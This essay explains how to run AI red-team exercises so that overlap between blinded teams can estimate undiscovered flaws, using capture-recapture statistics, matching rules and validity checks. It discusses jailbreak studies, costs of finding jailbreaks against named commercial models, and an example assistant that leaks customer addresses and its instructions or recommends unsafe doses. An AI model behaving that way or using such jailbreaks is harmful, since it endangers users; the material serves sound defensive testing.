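# Designing AI red-team exercises so that overlap between teams can be interpreted

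## What does overlap between red teams tell you?

Red teaming a language model means having people or software try to make it misbehave, so that its developer can find and fix its weaknesses. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The term comes from the US military, which used it in the 1960s when modelling Soviet behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and reviews six exercises on models from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Some organisers chose specialists in fields like national security, health care or law. Others recruited crowd workers or people attending a live event, usually with a time limit, and some used language models as the attackers.

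The live events can be large and informal. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, the organisers of one exercise told a packed room of hackers, as a joke and a dare, that they would fail to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. *To Err is AI* (2024) collects the lessons from that exercise about how to report flaws. Developers also hire outsiders for less public testing. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* argues for using a range of independent external experts and acknowledges that no single process can capture every risk.

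Whatever its format, the exercise ends with a list of flaws. A flaw is a distinct weakness of the tested model, as the exercise's written rules define it. A finding is one team's report of a flaw, so several findings may describe the same flaw. The written rules matter because the field has no common ones. Participants at a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agreed that there were no best practices for this kind of testing, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* lists what it means to "break" a model among its open questions.

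A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know about the flaws the testers missed as well as those they found. The size of the exercise is a poor guide to this. One organiser among Feffer and colleagues' six cases published all 38,961 attacks, but nobody could tell from that figure whether the testers had nearly exhausted the model's weaknesses or had kept returning to a few easy ones. Some testers with limited time did return to the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, describe the developer's choice as one between more testing, which takes time and money, and release with failures still undiscovered. The number missed also affects whether fixing flaws is worthwhile. The security researcher Dan Geer, who took the question from Bruce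 Schneier, argues that removing one vulnerability out of six is a real improvement, while removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Suppose two red teams test the same model separately. Team A reports 30 flaws and team B reports 24, with 12 flaws on both lists. Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws.

A's list can serve as a test of B. Of the 30 flaws that A found, B found 12, so B's capture probability (the chance that B finds a given flaw during the exercise) is about 12/30, or 0.4. If B was equally good at finding all the other flaws, then its 24 are 40 per cent of everything there was to find, and the total is 24/0.4 = 60. Of those 60 the teams know 42, which leaves 18 that both missed. The calculation gives the same answer from the other side: A found 12 of B's 24, a rate of one half, and 30/0.5 is again 60. In symbols,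 with *a* and *b* for the two counts and *m* for the overlap, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

which statisticians call the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. A small overlap means a large total, since two teams that rarely run into each other's discoveries are probably searching a large space. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, a post by one of the company's data scientists, derives the same formula for bugs found inside and outside a company. Its example has 40 bugs found inside, 20 found outside and 4 in common, which makes 200. The post gives 100, because it takes the outsiders' success rate as 4 out of their own 20 bugs when it should be 4 out of the insiders' 40.

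With small counts the ratio runs high on average, because an overlap that falls short by chance raises the answer more than an equal excess lowers it. Had the two teams shared 10 flaws instead of 12, the estimate would be 72, and had they shared 14, it would be about 51. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and takes one off at the end:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For teams A and B, the corrected estimate is 31 × 25 / 13 − 1, or about 58.6 total flaws, which means roughly 17 missed flaws instead of 18. The correction matters more when the overlap is small. In Geer's example, a biologist bands 41 frogs, later catches 62 and finds bands on six of them. The plain formula gives 424 frogs in the pond, and the corrected one gives 377.

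Chapman's version also gives an estimate when the overlap is zero, whereas the plain formula would divide by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) records a case of zero overlap: one AI tool built a system, another audited it, and none of the auditor's 12 findings matched anything the builder had noticed. If A and B had shared no flaws, Chapman's version would give an estimate of 774, which is best taken to mean that there are many flaws, not as a precise count.

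### Where the method comes from

Biologists know this as capture-recapture. They mark a catch, release it, catch again and count the marked animals. In *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021) trace the idea to John Graunt's estimates of plague in seventeenth-century England and Laplace's estimate of the population of France in 1802, both before Petersen's 1896 work on plaice. The method also works for people who appear on overlapping lists. A review by the US National Academies describes its use in counting the homeless and correcting the census, and human rights groups have used it to estimate the number of victims of a war from incomplete lists of names.

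Software engineers took up capture-recapture in the 1990s. Bell Labs required each reviewer of a design document to find a number of faults per page within a fixed range, and Vander Wiel and Votta proposed in 1993 to replace that quota with an estimate based on the overlap between reviewers. They tested the idea by simulation because they could not control how hard each fault was to find in real reviews. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied the case closest to two red teams. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, had the same purpose as a model developer, since they wanted an objective basis for deciding whether an inspection could stop. They also remarked that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number, so the software precedent is weaker support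 than its age suggests.

In *The Undiscovered*, a column for the USENIX association's magazine, Geer (2015) proposed applying the method to security by hiring three or more independent teams to run penetration tests (commissioned attempts to break into a system) against the same target and comparing what they found. He knew of nobody who had applied these techniques to undisclosed software vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) credits him with a cheaper variant, in which a company leaves one team's discoveries unfixed and checks whether a second team finds them again.

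Geer's column also covers a method for developers who won't leave known flaws unfixed. Two hunts of equal effort follow one another, and the developer fixes everything the first finds before the second begins. The drop in the number of flaws found shows how quickly they are running out. Aggarwal and Singh use the same method in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post for the bug-bounty company HackerOne. If the first hunt finds 80 vulnerabilities and the second finds 60, the estimated original number is 80²/(80 − 60) = 320. Their figures are invented, and the formula is sensitive to small changes: finding 70 in the second hunt would double the estimate to 640.

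No published red-team exercise on a language model seems to have used the overlap between blinded teams to estimate how many flaws they all missed. Blinded teams cannot learn what the others have tried or found until all have finished. Six searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no such exercise, but a developer may have run one privately, or someone may have published one under another name. The closest work is by Li and colleagues, who do not use teams. They draw tasks at random from the kind of use they expect after release, run the system on each, and label every failure as old or new. From that record they compute an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a failure of a new kind, and the limit is valid no matter when the developer chooses to stop. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies a related estimate to conditions that a deployed machine-learning system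 has rarely or never operated in. Both methods estimate how often something new will appear, whereas overlap is used to estimate how many flaws remain. These quantities can differ widely, because a model could have 18 undiscovered flaws that users almost never trigger, or one that they trigger daily.

### What has to hold

Going from 12/30 to 60 requires four conditions. Geer states them for wildlife: banding a frog does not change its behaviour, banded frogs mix back into the pond, every frog is equally likely to be caught, and the population stays the same. Most of these also apply to red teams.

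- The set of flaws stays fixed. All teams test a frozen target, meaning one version of the model with its system prompt, filters and settings. Suppose there really are 60 flaws and the developer repairs 15 of A's 30 before B begins. B, still finding 40 per cent of what is there, reports 18 flaws, of which 6 are on A's list, and the formula returns 90.
- The organisers match findings correctly. A match they overlook shrinks the overlap and so inflates the total.
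- Every finding counted is a real flaw. If six of the 12 flaws that only B reported turn out to be mistakes, B's count drops to 18, the estimated total drops from 60 to 45 and the missed flaws from 18 to 9.
- The teams are independent, in the sense that a flaw A found is no more and no less likely to be found by B than a flaw A missed.

The set of flaws must have a defined scope as well as stay unchanged. The Microsoft post restricts the estimate to bugs of a known class, because nobody can count a type of attack that no one has thought of yet. In a red-team exercise, the 60 therefore includes only flaws that are of the kinds covered by the rules and that teams working in these ways could in principle find. A weakness that neither team could have found is not in the 60, so it is not in the 18 either.

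Independence is the hardest assumption to meet, and it can fail even if the teams have no contact. They may have read the same public write-ups or bought the same tools. Some flaws may also be easier for everybody to find, in which case both teams find them, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low. Statisticians call any such link dependence. It is positive when one team's finding a flaw makes the other team more likely to find it, and negative when it makes the other team less likely to.

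Some testers reject the whole approach. A post on the software-testing site DevelopSense objects that people do not find bugs at a steady or random rate. Discoveries cluster as the tester learns the product, and the author thinks the Lincoln Index suits little besides typing errors. The estimate does not require a steady rate, so clustering alone does not invalidate it. It becomes a problem when both teams' discoveries cluster in the same place, which is dependence again. The author also complains that the method gives every problem equal value. That objection holds, since the 18 could all be trivial.

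### The empty cell

Put the two lists in a table and the difficulty is plain.

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| A missed it | 12 | x | 12 + x |
| Total | 24 | 18 + x | 42 + x |

The teams' reports fill three cells of the table, but nobody can observe the fourth, x, which counts the flaws that both teams missed. Bell (1992), in *Using Information from Demographic Analysis in Post-Enumeration Survey Estimation*, used the same kind of table at the US Census Bureau. His two "teams" were the 1990 census and a follow-up survey, and the unobserved cell counted the people that neither had reached. He describes the problem as estimating four quantities from three pieces of data, so estimating x requires an assumption or additional data.

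The usual supplier is an assumption about the odds ratio, written θ, which measures how strongly one team's success goes with the other's. Among the flaws that A found, B found 12 and missed 18, so B's odds were 12 to 18. Among the flaws that A missed, B found 12 and missed x, so its odds were 12 to x. Dividing the one by the other gives

θ = (12/18) / (12/x) = x/18, so x = 18θ.

Independence means θ = 1, so the odds are equal and x is 18, as before. Other values of θ fit the reports just as well.

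| θ | Missed by both (x) | Total flaws | B's success on flaws A found | B's success on flaws A missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 51 | 40% | 57% |
| 1 | 18 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 54 | 96 | 40% | 18% |

In the bottom row, the teams have the same habits, B finds a much smaller share of the flaws A missed than of the flaws A found, and the model has 54 undiscovered flaws instead of 18. The teams' reports are identical in all three rows, and a longer exercise would not distinguish the rows either. If every count were ten times larger, so that A found 300 flaws, B found 240 and the overlap was 120, the possible totals would be 510, 600 and 960.

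Das and colleagues write, about population estimates in general, that without added assumptions the observed lists are "completely uninformative" about the share of the population they captured. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that models fitting the same data equally well can give arbitrarily different estimates of the total. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a model's total is right, because fit is measured only on the three observed cells.

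There is some reason to expect θ above 1, at least for teams that work alike. Bell could estimate θ for men in the census and the survey because he had outside data from demographic analysis on the ratio of men to women in each age and race group. He assumed independence for women and calculated the θ for men that would reproduce those ratios. For black men over 20, and for other men between 30 and 64, the estimate was more than two standard errors above 1, which means the census and the survey tended to miss the same men.

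An organiser who is sure that θ is at least 1 can read the estimate of 60 flaws as a lower bound, apart from sampling error. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) treats its own overlap with similar caution. It used two automatic filters to pick out markets of a certain kind from a sample of 2,000. The filters flagged 49 and 56, with 30 in common, and Chapman's formula gave about 91. Because the filters' errors were probably correlated, the paper uses this figure as a diagnostic, not as a population total.

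The estimate may no longer be a lower bound if the teams concentrated on different areas, even by accident. Das and colleagues imagine a population split equally over two regions. One list catches 90 per cent of the people in the first region and 10 per cent in the second, and another list does the reverse. Each list covers half the population, yet a person on the second list has only an 18 per cent chance of being on the first. With 100 people, the lists would hold 50 names each and share nine, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the population would be about 278. Two red teams with different specialities could similarly make a model appear to have many more undiscovered flaws than it does.

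### What a third team adds

Reports from two teams give no information about θ, but reports from three teams give some. Cruyff, van der Heijden and Böhning explain in *Some ideas on teaching capture-recapture techniques in epidemiology and the social sciences* that three lists sort the population into eight cells. Seven have counts, and the eighth, for members on none of the lists, necessarily has no count. Suppose team C joins A and B and reports 32 flaws, distributed as follows.

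| Who found the flaw | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 |
| A and B only | 8 |
| A and C only | 6 |
| B and C only | 4 |
| A only | 12 |
| B only | 8 |
| C only | 18 |
| Nobody | x |

Team A has still found 30 flaws and team B 24, with 12 in common. But the three teams together have now found 60, which is the total estimated from the overlap between A and B. Either nothing is left to find or that estimate was too low. The other pairs suggest it was too low, since A and C share 10 flaws and B and C share 8, and each overlap gives an estimate of 96.

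The discrepancy arises because A and B tend to find the same flaws, as C's list shows. The table for A and B is complete for the 32 flaws that C found: both teams found 4, A but not B found 6, B but not A found 4, and neither found 18. The odds ratio is therefore (4 × 18)/(6 × 4) = 3. If the same ratio holds among the flaws that C missed, then x = 3 × (12 × 8)/8 = 36, and the total is 96.

That assumption can't be checked for the flaws C missed, because x, the number that A and B also missed, is unknown. If A and B are independent among those flaws, x is 12 and the total is 72. If their odds ratio there is 6, x is 72 and the total is 132. Statisticians call a difference between the odds ratios inside and outside C's list a three-way interaction, and seven counts are too few to estimate it along with everything else. There is no particular reason to expect it to be zero. The flaws that C missed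 may be the obscure ones, where A and B either share some rare trick or have nothing in common.

Adding more teams does not remove the need for an assumption about how their findings are related. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that in the standard model, for any number of lists, the analyst must set the highest-order interaction to zero or make some other assumption instead. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) adds that this assumption gets harder to interpret beyond three lists. It describes an alternative, which is to measure the features that make items easier or harder to catch and assume that the lists are independent only among items that share those features. This is still an assumption, but an organiser can use knowledge of the flaws to argue for or against it.

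So the missing information has to come from how the exercise is run. Bell could look up the ratio of men to women, but no reference work lists a language model's flaws. Unlike the Census Bureau, the organiser of a red-team exercise can plan for this before anyone starts. Keeping the teams apart removes one source of dependence. A random arm, in which someone tests cases drawn at random from a written list, produces a sample that doesn't depend on either team's habits. Planted flaws have a known total, so the organiser can count how many of them both teams missed. Each of these measures narrows the range of θ that the organiser can defend, and so the range of totals. If no value of θ is defensible, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise that "no estimate of the population size should be produced", and A and B's organiser would then report 42 known flaws and leave the total blank.

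## When do two teams' reports count as the same flaw?

Even the count of 42 known flaws depends on judgement. Teams A and B submit 54 findings between them, and someone has to conclude that 12 of A's describe the same flaws as 12 of B's. A stricter reader might accept only 8 matches, which would raise the estimated total from 60 flaws to 90, while a more generous one might accept 16, which would lower it to 45. Organisers who settle the matching rule after the reports arrive already know which version gives the lower estimate of missed flaws. Before testing starts, organisers should therefore write down which model the teams will test, what counts as one flaw, how much evidence makes a finding real, and who decides whether two findings match.

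### One frozen target

The estimate assumes that both teams search the same set of flaws, but two models that look interchangeable can have different flaws. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own filtering and mixing choices. For each recipe, they took three base models that differed only in their pretraining seed, the number that fixes a model's initial weights and the order in which it reads the text. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, again changing only a seed, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a refusal) 20 times, and they compared how often each prompt broke each model.

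| What the two models share | Correlation between their failure rates, prompt by prompt | Share of prompts that reliably break one and also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. The set of prompts that worked changed almost as much when a model was retrained on the same data as when it was trained on different data. Even repeating a pretraining run with the same seed on different hardware produced models that correlated with the original run's models at only about 0.84.

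Suppose teams A and B test models from two different training runs. Each model has 60 flaws, and 61 per cent of the flaws in one also exist in the other. About 18 of the 30 flaws A finds then exist in B's model. B finds 40 per cent of the flaws in its model, so it reports about 7.3 of those 18. The formula gives 30 × 24 / 7.3, or about 98 flaws, but the two models together have only about 83. Organisers who pool results across versions of a model would make this mistake.

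The 61 per cent figure probably overstates the problem, because a prompt that works 95 per cent of the time on one model and 85 per cent on the other misses the nine-in-ten threshold even though the weakness is still there. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, with at most a billion parameters. A developer who updates a product usually keeps the pretraining run and changes what comes after it. The 0.984 figure is closer to that case, but its two models differed only in the order of their safety-training examples, and a real update changes much more.

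Organisers should freeze the tools, the degree of randomness, the limit on reply length and the filters, which are easy to forget. When researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, repeated the same harmful requests to commercial models, the providers' filters blocked some of them on one try and let them through on another (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Organisers who reach the model through a provider's interface can check for changes by sending a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the exercise. Chang and colleagues found that 50 random prompts were enough to identify the right pretraining run among 75, 98 per cent of the time. Their method recognised a run even after new safety training, however, so it would expose a swapped model but could miss a milder update. Organisers also need a rule for repairing a flaw that is too dangerous to leave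 open until the end.

Finders can report different flaws even when the target stays the same. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of AI model and software twice each to look for security bugs in one fixed version of a program. Depending on the combination, 35 to 83 per cent of the bugs found in either run were found in both. For A and B, the share is 12 out of 42, or 29 per cent, which is unremarkable for two separate teams.

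### What counts as one flaw

A red-team report usually contains a prompt, the technique behind it, the harmful behaviour that followed and, if someone has investigated, the underlying cause. Any of these could be used to decide whether two reports count as the same flaw. Suppose the tested model is an assistant for an online pharmacy and each team submits six reports.

| Report | Prompt | Technique | Behaviour | Underlying cause |
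|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | T1 | reveals a customer's address | output filter |
| A2 | 2 | T1 | recommends an unsafe dose | output filter |
| A3 | 3 | T2 | insults a customer | safety training |
| A4 | 4 | T3 | promises a false refund | safety training |
| A5 | 5 | T3 | reveals a customer's address | search tool |
| A6 | 6 | T4 | reveals its instructions | system prompt |
| B1 | 1 | T1 | reveals a customer's address | output filter |
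| B2 | 7 | T2 | recommends an unsafe dose | output filter |
| B3 | 8 | T5 | insults a customer | safety training |
| B4 | 9 | T5 | promises a false refund | safety training |
| B5 | 10 | T6 | invents a prescription | search tool |
| B6 | 11 | T6 | invents a prescription | search tool |

The same 12 reports give four different answers.

| Unit | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | Missed by both |
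|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6 | 6 | 1 | 36 | 25 |
| Technique | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Cause | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Prompts are a poor unit because the number of possible prompts has no natural limit. Causes make teams overlap too easily if the categories are broad. "Safety training" could cover half of what is wrong with a model, so two teams will nearly always share it. Counting each combination of technique and behaviour as one flaw does not solve the problem either. Here A has six such pairs and B has five, with only one in common, so the estimated total is 30, almost as high as for prompts.

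The best unit to count depends on how the developer will use the answer. A developer planning repairs wants to count causes, and software researchers have a practical test for this. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared bugs reported by AI agents with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed, and counted two reports as the same bug if repairing the root cause of either one would also resolve the other. The test is harder to apply to a language model, which has no faulty line of code. One round of retraining might remove several unrelated weaknesses, or only one wording of one weakness. A developer worried about harm to users may do better to count behaviours from a list written in advance, which adjudicators can apply without guessing at causes.

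Whichever main unit the organisers choose, teams should fill in the other fields too, so that flaws can be recounted by a different unit later. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of harmful add-ons for AI agents, distinguishes three levels of sameness: identical files, files that become identical after tidying the spacing, and files with a common structure. Its 8,414 records contain 7,562 different files, or 7,539 after tidying.

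Some reports are neither the same nor fully different. Timm and colleagues dealt with this problem inside a single list. They built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from a stock of 67 building blocks and ran them against commercial models, and many of the successes were likely to be variations on one idea. To discount the near-duplicates, they measured the similarity of two candidates *u* and *v* as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any block that every candidate contains. They then calculated an effective number of successes:

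N_eff = (Σ w_v)² / Σ_u Σ_v w_u w_v ρ_uv

Here ρ_uv is the similarity, which is 1 for a candidate compared with itself, and w_v is the probability that candidate *v* passes both a quick screen and a full test. Ten successes of equal weight count as ten if they share no blocks and as one if they all consist of the same blocks. If every pair has a similarity of one half, the ten count as 100/55, or about 1.8. The redundancy factor is the undiscounted count, calculated with the similarity between different candidates set to zero, divided by N_eff.

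The paper multiplies the estimated cost of finding a working jailbreak by this factor, because finding one particular idea is harder than finding any of ten. It estimates the cost separately for five areas of misuse. In four of them, the cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, neither model yielded a jailbreak that met the paper's bar. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol yielded none in any area, and the paper puts the cost for them above $14,200 if such a jailbreak exists. A simpler calculation, dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found, gave $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini over all areas together. The two calculations also differ in other ways, such as the attacker's assumed testing procedure, so the gap between them reflects more than duplication.

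Organisers would still need a rule for matching the two teams' reports. This correction compares the ingredients of attacks, and two attacks with no ingredient in common can succeed through the same gap in a filter. The overlap formula also needs a yes or no for each pair of reports, which the correction does not give. But a low effective number would be a sign that A's 30 reported flaws may include fewer than 30 distinct ones.

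### How much evidence makes a finding real

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that breaks a model once may not break it again. If a flaw appears with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A flaw that appears 5 per cent of the time has a 10 per cent chance of reappearing in two tries, 64 per cent in 20 and 95 per cent in 59. A validity rule therefore has to state both the number of reruns and the number of successes required, because these numbers determine which flaws the exercise counts.

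| How often the flaw fires | Passes "at least 1 of 20" | Passes "at least 3 of 20" | Passes "at least 10 of 20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 5% | 64% | 8% | almost never |
| 20% | 99% | 79% | 0.3% |
| 50% | almost always | almost always | 59% |

Timm and colleagues required a jailbreak to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests in an area, then on half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75 per cent of a full set of 72. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's plain-language account, contrasts such a jailbreak with "a lucky one-off". For their cost estimate, Timm and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need 103 tries to tell a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20 per cent risk of rejecting the better one. Detecting a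 difference half that size would take roughly four times as many tries.

That bar suits a comparison between models, but it is too high for an exercise that looks for rare and serious failures. A flaw that occurs 5 per cent of the time would not pass it, yet would cause about 5,000 failures if users triggered the situation 100,000 times. For the same reason, when the FAR.AI researchers sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, they counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of ten runs.

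The organisers should do one set of reruns for each flaw and apply the result to both teams. Suppose each of the 60 flaws appears in 5 per cent of attempts, and a flaw passes if it appears at least once in 20 reruns. If each team confirms its own findings, a shared flaw has to pass two sets of reruns, and only about 5 of the 12 do. A would keep 19 flaws and B 15, so the formula would still give about 60, but one match more or fewer would now change the estimate by 10 or more. If the organisers do one set of reruns for each flaw, about 8 shared flaws remain and the estimate is about 38, which is the number of flaws in the model that pass.

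#### Who judges the output

A person or a program also has to decide whether each output is a failure by the model at all. Many red-teaming tools decide by looking for telltale words. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, show that this can produce mostly false reports when real successes are rare. They assume that a keyword judge recognises 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of failed attempts, and that 5 per cent of attempts succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge flags 45 of the 50 that succeeded and 285 of the 950 that failed, so 285 of the 330 reported successes, or about six in seven, are false.

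A second judge that checked only those 330 would raise the share of real successes from 14 to 57 per cent if it recognised 85 per cent of the real ones and wrongly passed 10 per cent of the rest. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same outputs, and Noumi and colleagues count such a pair as one judge. The error rates assumed here are rough working values, but a judge with measured error rates can also report many false successes. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judge against 600 human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of failed attempts and missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. At the same 5 per cent success rate, more than a third of the successes it reported would be false.

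A false finding usually appears on only one team's list, because two teams rarely make the same mistake. If six of A's 18 unshared findings and six of B's 12 are invalid, A has 24 real flaws, B has 18, and the overlap is still 12. The estimated total falls from 60 to 24 × 18 / 12 = 36, and the estimated number of flaws that both teams missed falls from 18 to 6. But both teams can report the same false finding if they rely on the same judge. If six of the 12 shared findings were false, removing them would raise the estimated total from 60 to 24 × 18 / 6 = 72.

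Some outputs are hard to judge because the connection fails, a filter cuts the reply short, or the model half complies. Noumi and colleagues warn that many tools record these as failed attempts, although a blocked or evasive reply is more likely than others to come from an attack that was working. In recent studies of bug-finding, Paina and colleagues leave inconclusive findings out when they calculate the share that is valid, while Galea Curmi and Wilde count unresolved ones against the model that reported them. If the 12 suspect findings in the running example were unresolved, both treatments would remove them from the lists and give a total of 36, while accepting them would give 60. The organisers should put unresolved findings in a separate category and publish both totals.

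### Matching the reports

Two adjudicators should read all the valid findings without knowing which team wrote which. Someone who takes no part in the judging replaces team names with codes that hide each team's identity, removes dates and recognisable formatting, and shuffles the reports. Otherwise an adjudicator who believes that the teams work alike may see matches that are not there. Each adjudicator first merges repeats within each team's list and then compares the lists. Merging matters because if five of A's 30 findings were repeats, A would have 25 flaws and the estimate would be 50.

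The matching rule should specify what two reports must agree on. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three AI models source files containing six publicly documented bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, with three attempts per model at each bug. A report counted only if it identified the bug's location, its root cause, the input that triggers it and a plausible consequence. They judged the reports by hand and left an automatic keyword grader out of the main results because it could not reliably distinguish the assigned bug from another real bug in the same file.

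Two of the six bugs were in the same file, so David and Gervais had to count successful attempts separately from distinct bugs found. GPT-5.5 found the assigned bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, but those five successes covered only two different bugs. In another attempt, it missed the assigned bug and found the other one in the file. David and Gervais counted that attempt as a failure but credited the model with three distinct bugs out of six. An overlap estimate should use the count of distinct flaws, including those a team wasn't asked to look for. If team A was asked to test medical advice and found a privacy flaw, that flaw belongs on A's list and can match one of B's.

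Before the real reports arrive, the adjudicators should try the rule on practice reports, compare their answers and rewrite any wording they interpreted differently. Timm and colleagues took this approach to judging outputs. Five people labelled the same 10 examples, discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions before labelling 600 responses.

#### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement, the share of decisions on which the adjudicators concur, is misleading here. A's 30 flaws and B's 24 form 720 pairs, and almost none of them match. Suppose each adjudicator marks 12 pairs as matches, but only 8 are the same pairs. They agree on 712 of the 720 pairs, or 98.9 per cent, because they both reject 704 of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

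κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each marked 12 pairs at random would agree on 96.7 per cent of the pairs, so kappa is (0.989 − 0.967) / (1 − 0.967), or about 0.66. Chang and colleagues obtained a similar 0.65 when two of them separately labelled 1,200 responses as refusals or not, and Timm and colleagues reached 0.80 on the part of their sample that two people labelled. Agreement can be much lower. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their reference bugs by hand, they rejected 12 and an AI reviewer rejected 17, but both rejected only 6 of the same bugs, giving a kappa of 0.29.

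Even with a kappa of 0.66, the two adjudicators agree on 8 matches and dispute another 8. The estimated total is 90 if the organisers accept only the agreed matches, and 45 if they accept every match that either adjudicator marked. Because the tie-break rule can change the estimate this much, the organisers must choose it in advance. Chang and colleagues, who had only two labellers, settled disagreements by discussion. Having a third adjudicator read the disputed pairs without seeing the earlier answers avoids the risk that the more confident person wins. Blind review can change the labels. When the FAR.AI team blindly relabelled 84 responses on which its automatic judge and a human had disagreed, it reversed the human's label in 18. The team relabelled only the disputed cases, so any mistakes that the judge and the human shared stayed in the data.

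Matching errors affect the estimate as unevenly as chance variation in the overlap does. Missing four of the 12 true matches raises the estimate from 60 to 90, while wrongly accepting four extra matches lowers it only to 45. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) acknowledges errors in both directions in its count of AI incidents from social media. It grouped 895 reports by the similarity of their wording, then by product and type of action within a 60-day window, and included a manual review of 14 widely reported incidents. Such errors distort a count of incidents less than they distort an overlap estimate.

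Automatic matching can save much of this labour. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a bug-finding system that treats two reports as duplicates if their crashes have the same signature. If the signatures differ, three language models compare the reports and decide by majority vote. Paina and colleagues' method first discards pairs of reports with little in common (97 per cent of the 17,177 pairs in their trial), then uses a language model to compare the rest. Tested against 67 matches that experts had confirmed, it found 97.6 per cent, and 98.8 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. Errors that rare would barely affect a count of 12 matches. But the method compares line numbers and code, which reports about a chatbot's behaviour don't contain, so an organiser would have to test such a matcher against human decisions on the practice reports before relying on it.

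## What does keeping the teams blind to each other achieve?

Careful matching can establish that 12 flaws are on both lists, but not how they got there. The estimate of 60 assumes that B found all 12 without help. Suppose someone on A tells B about six flaws that B would otherwise have missed, and B reports them too. B now has 30 flaws, the overlap is 18, and the formula gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. Together, the two lists still contain the same 42 flaws, but the estimated number that both teams missed has dropped from 18 to 8.

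Contact can also raise the estimate. If B learns what A has found and searches elsewhere, it might still report 24 flaws but share only four of them with A, and the formula gives 30 × 24 / 4 = 180. Together the teams have found 50 flaws. If the model really has 60, they have missed 10, but the estimate implies that they have missed 130. The developer learns of eight more flaws through this contact but can no longer tell how many are left.

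### When lists feed each other

Epidemiologists often can't prevent this kind of contact, because their lists come from services that deal with each other every day. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital staff who code a case in the hospital database are often the people who also notify the other registers. In a red-team exercise, an organiser who reads both teams' reports could create a similar link just by asking team B whether it has tried the topic where team A succeeded.

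Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call people whom one service passes to another "precaptured". They compare this to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them again in the second catch. If B finds a share *p* of the flaws unaided, and a share *q* of A's findings reaches B, then B reports a share p + q(1 − p) of A's flaws. With p = 0.4 and q = 1/3, that is 0.6, or 18 of A's 30. So the six extra flaws in the example could come from a leak of ten findings, four of which B would have found anyway. If all 30 leaked, B would have 42 flaws, the overlap would be 30, and the formula would return 42, which is the number the teams had already found between them.

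Jones and colleagues reanalysed data on problem drug users in England in 2009–10. The data came from lists of people in treatment, people arrested for possession and people on probation, which contained 192,551 names between them. The criminal justice system refers people to treatment, and some of those arrested end up on probation. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly and estimated the total number of users at 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000. The conventional rule for choosing between the models selects the one that gives 927,000, which is more than three times the published estimate and which experts consider infeasible.

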